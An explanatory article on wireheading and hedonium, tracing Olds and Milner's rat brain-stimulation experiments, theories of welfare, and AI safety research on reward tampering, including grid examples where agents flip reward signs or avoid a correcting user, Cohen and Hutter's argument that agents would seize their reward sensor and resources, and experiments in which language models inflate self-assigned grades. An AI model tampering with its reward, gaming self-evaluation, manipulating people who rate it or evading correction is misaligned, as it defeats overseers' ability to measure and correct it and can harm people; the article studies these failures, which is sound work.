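# Wireheading and Hedonium as Outcomes of a Misspecified AI Goal

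## Background: brain stimulation, AI goals and theories of welfare

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested in 2012 that an artificial intelligence (AI) instructed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that popular writing associates with pleasure. The AI could do this without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will, because its only instruction is to maximise pleasure, and a drip is an easier and steadier way to supply it than good company or satisfying work.

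Two such outcomes are wireheading and hedonium. Wireheading, as applied to people, means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, bypassing the events that normally cause it. Hedonium, or orgasmium, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible from given resources. An AI with the goal of making hedonium might have no use for human beings, because their bodies spend most of their energy on things other than enjoyment. The idea of wireheading goes back to an accident in a Canadian laboratory in the 1950s, and both ideas involve an old philosophical dispute about what makes a life go well.

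### The rats of 1954

The psychologist James Olds was studying a part of the rat midbrain that controls sleep, working in D. O. Hebb's group at McGill University. He fixed fine wires in a rat's brain and passed a weak current through them while the animal moved about freely. According to his 1956 *Scientific American* article, partly reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, one electrode missed its target and ended up in a nerve pathway nearer the front of the brain. Olds gave this rat a mild shock each time it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back there. At first he put this down to curiosity. On the second day he began giving a shock for every step towards a different corner, and the rat was there within five minutes. After that he could steer it almost anywhere in the box. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) records that he went home and announced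 a real discovery, one that would still be there the next day.

In December 1954, Olds and his McGill colleague Peter Milner published the formal experiment, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The most detailed figures here are second-hand, from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, revision notes for British school students. The experiment used 15 male rats, with electrodes in different places in the brain. After three days' recovery from surgery, each rat went into a box with a lever, and each press sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to the electrode. The rats were tested for two to four days, with the current on for three hours each day and then off for 30 minutes. The researchers divided the time into 30-second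 intervals and counted an interval as "responding" if the rat pressed the lever at least once in it.

| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
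| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The last column is the control, with the same rat, box and lever but no current. The drop from 75% or more to 21% or less in the four septal rats is therefore good evidence that the current kept them pressing. (The septal area lies near the midline of the forebrain.) The two rats in the bottom row pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that they disliked it. The table is weak evidence about the other sites, because most of those rows describe a single rat and the results for the two tegmental rats are at nearly opposite ends of the scale.

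A score of 92% also doesn't require frantic pressing, since a rat that pressed once every 25 seconds would have scored 100%. In the account that HedWeb reprints, Olds's first lever-pressing rat gave itself a pulse of current about every five seconds, or some 700 an hour. When Olds cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

### What the popular version adds

In the popular version of the story, the rats press the lever thousands of times an hour, ignore their food and die. Some versions replace the electric pulse with a drip of cocaine, which was not used in the experiment.

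The rates of thousands of presses an hour come from later work. One textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, attributes them to both men and to electrodes in the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that is not among the sites in the table. Another, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, more accurately cites Olds's 1956 article for rates of up to 5,000 presses an hour, with some rats pressing for 24 hours without rest. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave rates of around 5,000 an hour for the rear of the hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 for one spot in the tegmentum.

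The rats in the 1954 experiment could not have starved, because each session lasted only three and a half hours and, according to SimpleStudy, they could eat and drink normally outside the box. The researchers killed all 15 rats to determine the positions of the electrodes under a microscope.

Whether a rat becomes sated with brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is. Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing a lever for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times a day when it had the lever round the clock. The strongest result in the 1954 paper came from the septal area, so the image of an insatiable rat does not represent that paper well.

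The claim that stimulated rats ignore food has more support. Olds kept his first rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a brain shock halfway down the right one. The rat learned to stop at the halfway point and never went on to the mash. In a later test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Olds reported that well-fed rats tolerated far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone hungry for a day did for food, and he judged the drive for stimulation to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong. These tests were short, so the claim that rats would starve themselves for stimulation is an extrapolation.

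Olds found that hunger made rats press faster for stimulation at some brain sites, while at others their pressing depended on the level of male hormone. One castrated rat would not press at all when its hormone level was low, even for a strong current, but pressed readily for a weak one after an injection of testosterone. He took this as a sign that the electrode excites cells that normally mediate the effects of food and sex. A rat normally has to find food before those cells fire, but the current makes them fire without any food.

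As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the original paper inferred that the pulse was rewarding or reinforcing in its own right, because the rats got nothing else for pressing and the pulse reinforced the habit about as well as natural rewards do. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, goes further and credits Olds and Milner with having brought pleasure into the brain. Pressing shows that an animal will work for something, but it doesn't establish that the animal feels pleasure, because later research found that wanting a thing and liking it can differ.

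The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) and its sequels, a wirehead is a person with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain. Niven's wireheads usually die of self-neglect, like the rats in his account of the brain-stimulation experiment.

### Goals, rewards and proxies

In a machine, too, a signal can occur without the events that normally produce it. Suppose a household robot minds a baby at night. The parents want the baby to be well and contented. Contentment is hard to measure, so the manufacturer puts a microphone by the cot and uses quiet as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. In training, the robot gets one point for every minute in which the microphone picks up no crying, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to the points. These points are the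 reward, the numerical signal that engineers use to train a learning system, or that the system may come to pursue.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, which the agent (the system that chooses between actions) tries to make as high as possible. If U(s) is the number for state s, and P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to s, the agent picks the action with the greatest sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all the states that might result. Reward is used to train the robot, whereas a utility function describes what the finished robot aims at. Training on points for quiet might produce a robot that aims at quiet, at the points, or at something else that happened to go along with both.

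Suppose that this robot has the simplest utility function, the number of minutes in the night for which the microphone registers no crying. An eight-hour night has 480 minutes. Feeding and rocking the baby whenever it wakes might leave 40 minutes of crying, for a score of 440. Putting a sedative in the bottle might leave five, for a score of 475. Unplugging the microphone scores the full 480 if a dead line counts as silence. These figures are invented. A robot that can foresee the results of all three options will unplug the microphone, or use the sedative if it cannot reach the plug. Its goal is misspecified, meaning that the goal's literal content (a silent microphone) differs from what the designers wanted (a contented baby).

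A weaker robot that could only feed and rock the baby would have the same fault but never show it, because the action that gives the best microphone reading would also be the best one available for the baby. The parents might be delighted with it for years without learning what it would do if it could do more.

### Three theories of welfare

A better microphone would help only up to a point, because someone still has to decide what it should detect. The corresponding question about people is what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups.

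Hedonism about welfare is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse for the one who lives it. On this view, two lives that feel the same are equally good for those who live them, however much their circumstances differ.

According to preference-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She must actually get it, so a woman who wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes she has one is worse off than she thinks.

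According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Pleasure may be on the list too, but it is not the only item.

In everyday cases it hardly matters which of these theories is right. A surgeon who sets a broken leg spares the patient pain, does what she wants, and restores the use of a limb she needs for most of the things on any list of what is good for a person. The theories agree partly because people mostly want what they will enjoy, and tend to enjoy the things on those lists, including friendship, knowledge and doing something well. They also agree because helpers such as surgeons and friends have been able to change a person's circumstances but have left her tastes and capacities much as they were.

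A helper that could redesign minds would be under no such limit. It could maximize a person's pleasure while letting everything else in their life decay, and by hedonism's standard it would have done very well. It could satisfy someone's preferences by changing them, so that the person wants only for a lamp in the corner to stay lit, and then leaving the lamp on. (Many who hold the preference view would rule this out, for instance by counting only the preferences the person had before the change.) It could produce people who accumulate knowledge and achievements but take no pleasure in them. The hungry rat in the maze is a small example of the same problem. Seeking reward normally leads a rat to food, but the electrode gave it reward without food.

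The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* criticises the suggestion that programming a superintelligent machine to maximise pleasure could make it safe. It begins with a variation on the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user any experiences she liked. In the variation, a team of scientists offers to wire up your brain for "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of a very long life. Someone who declines seems to care about something besides how life feels, though a hedonist may attribute the refusal to fear of the unfamiliar.

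### Four outcomes

Talk of an AI that "wireheads" can refer to at least four different things.

In agent wireheading, an AI raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, without doing the intended task. It need not involve anyone's brain. For example, a robot meant to calm a crying baby might unplug the microphone that detects the crying. The baby would keep crying, and the robot might have no further reason to calm it, except that the parents might come and plug the microphone back in. The technical literature also uses a wider term, reward tampering, which includes agent wireheading.

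The machine may instead stimulate human brains, which is human wireheading. Marcus's drip is an example. The people still exist and, if the stimulation works, they feel extremely good. Olds's rats don't fit neatly into either this outcome or the first, because each rat both pressed the lever and received the current, whereas here the machine controls the stimulation and people receive it.

In the third outcome, the machine replaces people with hedonium. By assumption, this creates a great deal of pleasure, but nobody who was alive when the machine started experiences it. In the fourth, the machine fills space with a proxy that feels nothing, like a nursery robot that swaps the baby for a doll. If the machine's goal literally specifies smiles, billions of tiny smiling faces made from any available material would satisfy it as well as happy people do and take up less room.

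The four cases call for different precautions. Locking the microphone's plug in place prevents the first but not the sedative or the doll, because there the microphone works correctly and the silence is real. Their value also depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist has no reason to want a universe of smiling faces, but may have to accept that hedonium is the best possible use of matter. Someone who values other goods besides pleasure will reject both, but cannot object to hedonium on the grounds that no one is there to enjoy it.

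## Two meanings of wireheading: the machine's reward and the human brain

Agent wireheading and human wireheading are different faults. In agent wireheading, an AI tampers with its own reward signal, so the reward rises but no longer measures what it was meant to measure. In human wireheading, an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure stimulates people's brains. Its reward accurately reflects the increase in pleasure, so a tamper-proof reward system would not stop it.

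In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes human wireheading as artificial stimulation of part of the brain "rather than genuine experiences". A hedonist would object to that wording, since the pleasure of a stimulated brain is as real an experience as any other.

### Two routes to a higher number

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put agent wireheading into mathematical form. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward.) They separate the reward that an agent observes from the reward that its designers intended. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, let Θ_t be the settings of the reward function running in the machine at that time, and let Θ* be the settings the designers have in mind. Then:

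- observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)
- intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

Observed reward depends on both the state of the world and the settings, so an agent can raise it by changing either. The designers hope the agent will change the state of the world, but an agent that only maximises observed reward has no reason to prefer that to changing the settings.

Everitt and colleagues trace these routes with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their possible effects. The agent can gain reward by changing the settings only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through the settings, to a later reward. Without such a chain, tampering would gain the agent nothing, however capable it is, provided that the diagram is accurate. Finding a chain doesn't prove that the agent will tamper, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

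In the running example, an agent can push some rocks and a diamond around a small grid with a goal area. The reward at each step is d times the number of diamonds in the goal area plus r times the number of rocks there, where d and r are each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, so they intend d = +1 and r = −1, but by mistake both signs start out reversed. One square represents the user, and stepping on it corrects both signs. Two other squares flip the sign of d or r whenever the agent steps on them.

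The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and then does the intended task brings in the diamond and scores 1 per step. If it avoids the user and flips d itself, rocks and diamonds both count positively, so it can bring in all three objects and score 3. An optimal reward-maximising agent does this. Under the intended settings, the same arrangement is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

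An agent can also corrupt the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, and stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to that view, like a picture taped over part of a camera lens. The agent sees four squares at a time, so it covers all four with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that stops driving once it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived.

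Dodging a correction also counts as reward tampering. The agent in the first grid does this if it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks, even though it has not touched the settings or faked anything. Everitt and colleagues count Olds and Milner's rats as a real case of tampering with a reward function.

### Armstrong's barometers

The grid example specifies in advance which squares are part of the reward function. Outside a grid, someone has to make that judgement, and Armstrong looked for a definition that would help. He imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize every barometer in the world and set them all to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong regards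 all of these as clear cases of wireheading.

Armstrong then supposes that the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would raise the air pressure everywhere, as instructed, but would be a disaster. He calls this a failure of alignment (the machine's goal doesn't match what people wanted) but not wireheading. It is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, which means satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats its intention.

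He says an agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the intended goal. The channel is supposed to measure progress towards that goal, but no longer does so after the manipulation. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing it measures. A barometer and the air immediately around it are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide plan acts on something as large as the goal itself.

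If the AI makes the domes larger, they eventually merge into one dome around the planet, and pumping air into that dome is no longer wireheading. At some sizes in between, there must be no clear answer to whether the AI is wireheading. One reader replied that an AI would be unlikely to build domes of these sizes, because no reasonably simple goal would lead it to prefer a middle-sized dome to both a small one and a global one. This seems right about how an AI would behave, but it doesn't make the definition of wireheading more precise.

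Whether an AI's behavior counts as wireheading also depends on the size of the world around it. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI that was supposed to finish the course found that it could score more by going in circles and hitting the same targets. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of what there is to do in that game. The case for calling it wireheading would be stronger if an AI ran up its score by going in circles in one corner of a city-building game, where the score is meant to reflect housing, taxes and amenities.

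He also insists that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether an act counts as wireheading depends on what the designers wanted the measurement for. If two programs compete for the highest score and nobody cares how they get it, a program that takes control of the scoreboard has done its job. The purpose of the measurement matters a good deal when a person is being measured.

### People as measuring instruments

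Many AI systems get their reward from people, who press a button, rate an answer or click "like". These people are part of how the reward is measured, so an AI can tamper with the measurement by changing them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called wireheading particularly concerning in such cases because the agent gains a reason to coerce or harm the people who supply its reward. They also expected this form of wireheading to be especially hard to avoid.

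*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) points out that wireheading of this kind happens in the user, not the AI. The paper uses the word to mean changing what someone prefers, which need not involve pleasure. A machine rewarded for approval could obtain it by flattering people, threatening them or altering them so that they approve, and an electrode in the pleasure system is only one option. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Everitt lists the preferences of a user who gives feedback among the things an agent may tamper with, along with its reward function and its observations.

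Milder forms of wireheading may already exist. Everitt and colleagues mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. If so, and if the designers meant the algorithms to show people useful content, these systems already tamper with their reward.

The two meanings of wireheading can describe a single act. Suppose an AI puts an electrode in someone's brain and she reports that she has never been happier. If its designers wanted her to flourish and used her happiness as a proxy, the AI has wireheaded itself by wireheading her, because it has tampered with the proxy, which is measured through her brain. If they wanted her only to feel pleasure, the AI has done what they asked and has wireheaded her but not itself.

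The usual precautions against tampering work badly here. An engineer can lock a microphone plug in place or put a barometer behind glass, but keeping the machine away from a person it is supposed to help would also stop it from helping her.

### Whether a self-wireheading agent would be harmless

An AI that corrupts only its own reward signal might seem the least worrying failure. It would already have all the reward it could get, so it would have no reason to bother anyone, and its owners would be left with a useless machine.

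Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable artificial agent would be dangerous. They consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send it a high reward when something about the world satisfies them, and it has to work out what that was. Everything it has seen fits two explanations. The reward could depend on the state of the world that satisfied the people, or on the number that reaches the sensor. The two explanations make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes with the sensor.

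An agent that takes both explanations seriously has a reason to test them by briefly interfering with the sensor. When it fakes a high number, it observes a high number, as the second explanation predicted. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

The danger comes from how the agent then protects its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's popular account in The Conversation, describes an agent that reads its reward through a camera and tries to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a human being might damage the camera, and the agent can always reduce the risk by using more energy, which people also need.

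Even though the reward can never exceed 1, the agent can keep raising its expected total by protecting the camera. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 each year until something breaks the camera, and the risk of that is 1% a year. On average it will collect 100. If it cuts the risk to 0.1%, it will collect 1,000. Each further reduction adds more than the one before, and the agent has no other use for the energy. If a short-sighted agent valued each year's reward at half the previous year's, the same reduction in risk would raise its expected total only from about 1.98 to 2.00, and a modest drawback would be enough to deter it. This is the appeal of myopia, one of the remedies the paper discusses, in which the agent cares only about the near future.

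The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, says that the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The paper itself has six, which in plain words are:

- A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
- It understands the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts on them rationally.
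- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is just the number at the sensor.
- It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
- If people can't think of a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably do it.
- An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at a game that it is possible to win. Here the opponent is humanity and the game is control of resources.

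The last of these restricts the argument to systems far beyond human ability, since people could repair a machine that wireheads but can't defend itself. The assumption about bias is also open to doubt. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler idea than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that keeps track of chess games". But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a model that includes computers and cameras, so the second idea adds little complexity.

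Another way to discourage wireheading is to change how the agent handles uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst result under the explanations the agent finds plausible. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent considers two explanations plausible, that reward is just a number and that it depends on satisfying people. Honest work is worth 60 under both, while seizing the sensor is worth 100 under the first and 0 under the second. The agent gives the first explanation a probability of 10%, and testing which is right lowers the value of the result by 1. An ordinary agent that tests first, and seizes the sensor only if the test confirms the first explanation, expects 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 59 = 63. This is more than the 60 from honest work, so it runs the test. The pessimistic agent keeps working, because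 its worst case is 59 if it tests and 60 if it works. The paper also says that stable wireheading might require control of all existing infrastructure.

### Agents that judge plans by their present goal

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more direct remedy in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. His agent judges every future it imagines by its present reward function. In the notation above, at time k it adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_t). Suppose a nursery robot's present function gives points for contented babies. Rewriting the function so that everything gets full marks wouldn't make any baby more contented, so the present function gives that plan no points, and the robot has no reason to carry it out.

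The idea has two versions, which lead to very different behavior. Everitt and colleagues worked out what an agent would do under each in the grid where rocks and diamonds have the wrong signs, and compared the two with two designs in which the agent tries to learn the intended function.

| How the agent judges plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Makes both signs positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
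| By its present function, allowing for how a change of function would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring any such change | Neither avoids the user nor flips the signs, and collects diamonds |
| By the intended function, which it infers from what the user does | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

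The rock collector in the second row has no incentive to fake its reward, so it is not a wireheader. It still avoids the user, because a correction would turn it into a diamond collector, which would be a loss by its present function. Protection against wireheading can therefore come with resistance to correction, unless the designers choose one of the versions below it in the table.

These results depend on further assumptions, for example that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may have a reason to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Judging by the present function also doesn't solve the problem of the taped-over lens, because a function that scores camera images will give the highest score to a picture of a diamond. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest applying the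 function to the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture over its own lens can still correctly believe that there is no diamond behind it. However, the designers would have to interpret those beliefs, which is itself a hard problem.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes that an agent should treat reward as evidence about its utility function, not as the thing to maximise. An agent can fake evidence too, so the design also restricts which actions it may take. This restriction is defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs, and the designers don't have to list in advance which actions count as wireheading.

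None of this helps if the goal is wrong, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that judges plans by its present goal of maximising human pleasure will refuse to tamper with its own reward, but it will still have strong reason to wire up human brains for pleasure.

### Turner's argument about reward

The arguments so far concern agents that pursue reward or a function their designers wrote down. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published on his website TurnTrout, argues that training with reward doesn't normally produce such agents. It describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that had just led to this, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. None of those computations concerned the button, so the press doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it.

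Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more and pick up less rubbish, so a robot that cares about picking up rubbish would decide not to. Schmidhuber's agents are designed to reason this way, but the robot would do so without being designed to. Turner thinks most people don't wirehead for the same reason, because they care about things like their dogs and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring.

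Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with high reward as much as for high reward itself. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in the room, training favours robots that seek red objects just as much as robots that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but it produced animals that mostly want other things.

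Turner himself accepts some limits to the argument. He grants that some people care strongly about reward, and that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would wirehead and kill anyone in its way, though he doubts that any real system will resemble it. The writer Gwern objects more broadly that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward, a view recorded in the online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Some tasks also seem to require aiming at reward. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must quickly find out what earns points in each, and it is hard to see how it could do so without deliberately looking for the source of the points.

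A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward looks more like Cohen's agent, while one that acts on habits built up in training looks more like Turner's. Many systems fall between the two. *Reward Function Design* explains that planning systems often judge plans by a learned estimate of how good they are, not by the reward function itself. This estimate can be badly wrong about situations unlike those in training, which ingenious plans tend to create. Such a system might accept or reject a plan to tamper with its reward, depending on what its estimate had come to track.

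In a later defence of the essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would have no concept of reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, including stories about AIs that crave it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

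He also distinguishes it from the cheating that people often observe in language models. A model that is supposed to write a program, but instead writes out the answers that the tests expect, passes in an unintended way. It hasn't changed the process that computes its reward, and it might not be pursuing reward at all. For evidence about tampering, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic, which gave a model a series of tasks leading up to a chance to modify its own reward function. By his account, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Models from that period are long out of date, and the low rate doesn't show why the model didn't tamper more often.

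### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first posted in November 2025, tested what happens when a model can set its own reward. They began with a short proof, which assumes that a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that does one round of honest work and then tampers forever ends up at least 1 − r behind an agent that tampers from the start. If honest work earns 0.2, the agent gets 0.8 less reward for each round of it. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since nobody in this setup ever notices the tampering or takes the action away. They then ran an experiment to test whether real models learn to behave like this.

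They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of accuracy set the model's reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

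On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. ROUGE measured accuracy by counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summarisation, it was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and about 0.37 came from the reward. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

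Wireheading did not always stop a model from doing its task. Llama mostly stopped doing the work when it could grade itself, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

By Armstrong's definition this is wireheading, because a single number was supposed to measure the quality of an answer and stopped doing so. It is weaker evidence against Turner's view. The training method, REINFORCE, makes outputs more likely when they are followed by a higher reward than usual, and high grades always were. A model could therefore learn to write high grades without having any aim concerning reward. Turner has said he would change his mind if a system, after ordinary training, chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. Africa and Ting's models never faced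 that choice, because they could both do the task and award themselves full marks.

Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the extra inflation in these two models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model that understands what its grades are for. Such a model might inflate them to win people's trust or to influence whether its developers release it. Their experiment could not have detected this, because it gave the models' grades no consequences beyond the reward.

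## How a goal of making people happy can lead to direct stimulation of the brain

An AI that never tampers with its reward may still stimulate human brains directly if its goal is to make people happy. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The AI's goal names a proxy for what its designers want, such as the total pleasure in human brains.
2. The AI carries out whichever available plan scores highest on that proxy.
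3. Direct stimulation is one of the available plans, and it yields more of the proxy per unit of resource than good lives do.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against it.

If these premises are true, an AI that uses any resources to support good lives could always raise its score by using them for stimulation instead, so it will choose stimulation. The premises do not establish whether this outcome would be bad, and a hedonist might welcome it.

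Designers use proxies because they don't know how to specify what they want. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Other human terms, such as fulfilling our nature, would need definitions too, and the full definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

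*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts. Contracts are incomplete because covering every eventuality is impossible or too expensive. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, since engineers may not know how to make a machine learn some part of what they want, or may be unable to build it into a working system.

Bostrom's programmer writes the goal by hand, whereas today's language models are trained on examples and on people's ratings. Their developers don't have to define happiness, but a rating is also a proxy. A person may rate an answer highly because it is flattering.

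The premise that the AI maximises its proxy is more doubtful for current systems. As Turner argues, training on a measure of happiness might produce a system that aims at something else. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) sets this problem aside by discussing a future machine whose utility function refers to states of the world and which is extremely good at bringing about the states it ranks highest.

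Stimulating the brain directly may take fewer resources than providing a good life. A happy life takes decades of food, shelter, company and luck, and many of its hours are not especially pleasant, while Olds's rats worked for hours for a few volts. However, his rat with a septal electrode lost interest when it had constant access to the lever, so a crude electrode might not keep a person happy for long. The premise only requires that a capable AI could find some method that works and takes fewer resources than a good life. Nobody has demonstrated such a method in people, but the ordinary causes of pleasure are probably not the ones that take the fewest resources, because evolution did not select them for that.

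Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website about AI alignment, answers the objection that the last premise is too strong because happiness seems to bring other goods with it. The article explains why an AI that aims at happiness would not protect freedom, even though free people tend to be happier. A machine that can only make small changes might give people a little more freedom because that makes them a little happier. A powerful machine would compare freedom with every other way of producing happiness, and it could produce more by setting a large number of brains to maximum happiness.

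### From smiles to electrodes

In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher retells Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation. The designers first tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. It paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a beaming smile, which is less work. They then tell it to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Finally, they tell it to make people happy. It puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on permanently.

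Changing the goal from smiles to happiness improves it. People with paralysed faces might be miserable, whereas people with electrodes in their pleasure centres would feel wonderful if the electrodes worked. But the new goal doesn't lead to better lives in any other respect, because the designers still assumed, without writing it down, that the AI would make people happy in one of the usual ways. Danaher attributes such oversights to human biases and filters, which keep some ways of reaching a goal from occurring to us.

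In perverse instantiation, the AI does what its goal requires, and the damage to everything else is a side effect. A reader points out in the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, that the AI needs no motive to twist its goal, whereas a fairy-tale genie often twists a wish to teach someone a lesson. Critics argue that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant. Bostrom answers that knowing this wouldn't change its goal.

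Danaher finds it hard to decide how seriously to take possibilities this strange, because they might be likely for a sufficiently advanced AI or might be far-fetched. Bostrom's examples show that the literal goal permits these outcomes, but not how probable they are.

### A genie that follows orders to the letter

Muehlhauser and Helm also use a genie, but theirs has no malice. It says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

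They give the genie two properties, superpower and literalness. Its power lets it use methods that nobody expects, and its literalness means that it recognises only what its instructions specify. The combination is dangerous. A literal-minded genie with little power could do little harm, and a powerful genie would be very useful if it also shared people's unstated wishes.

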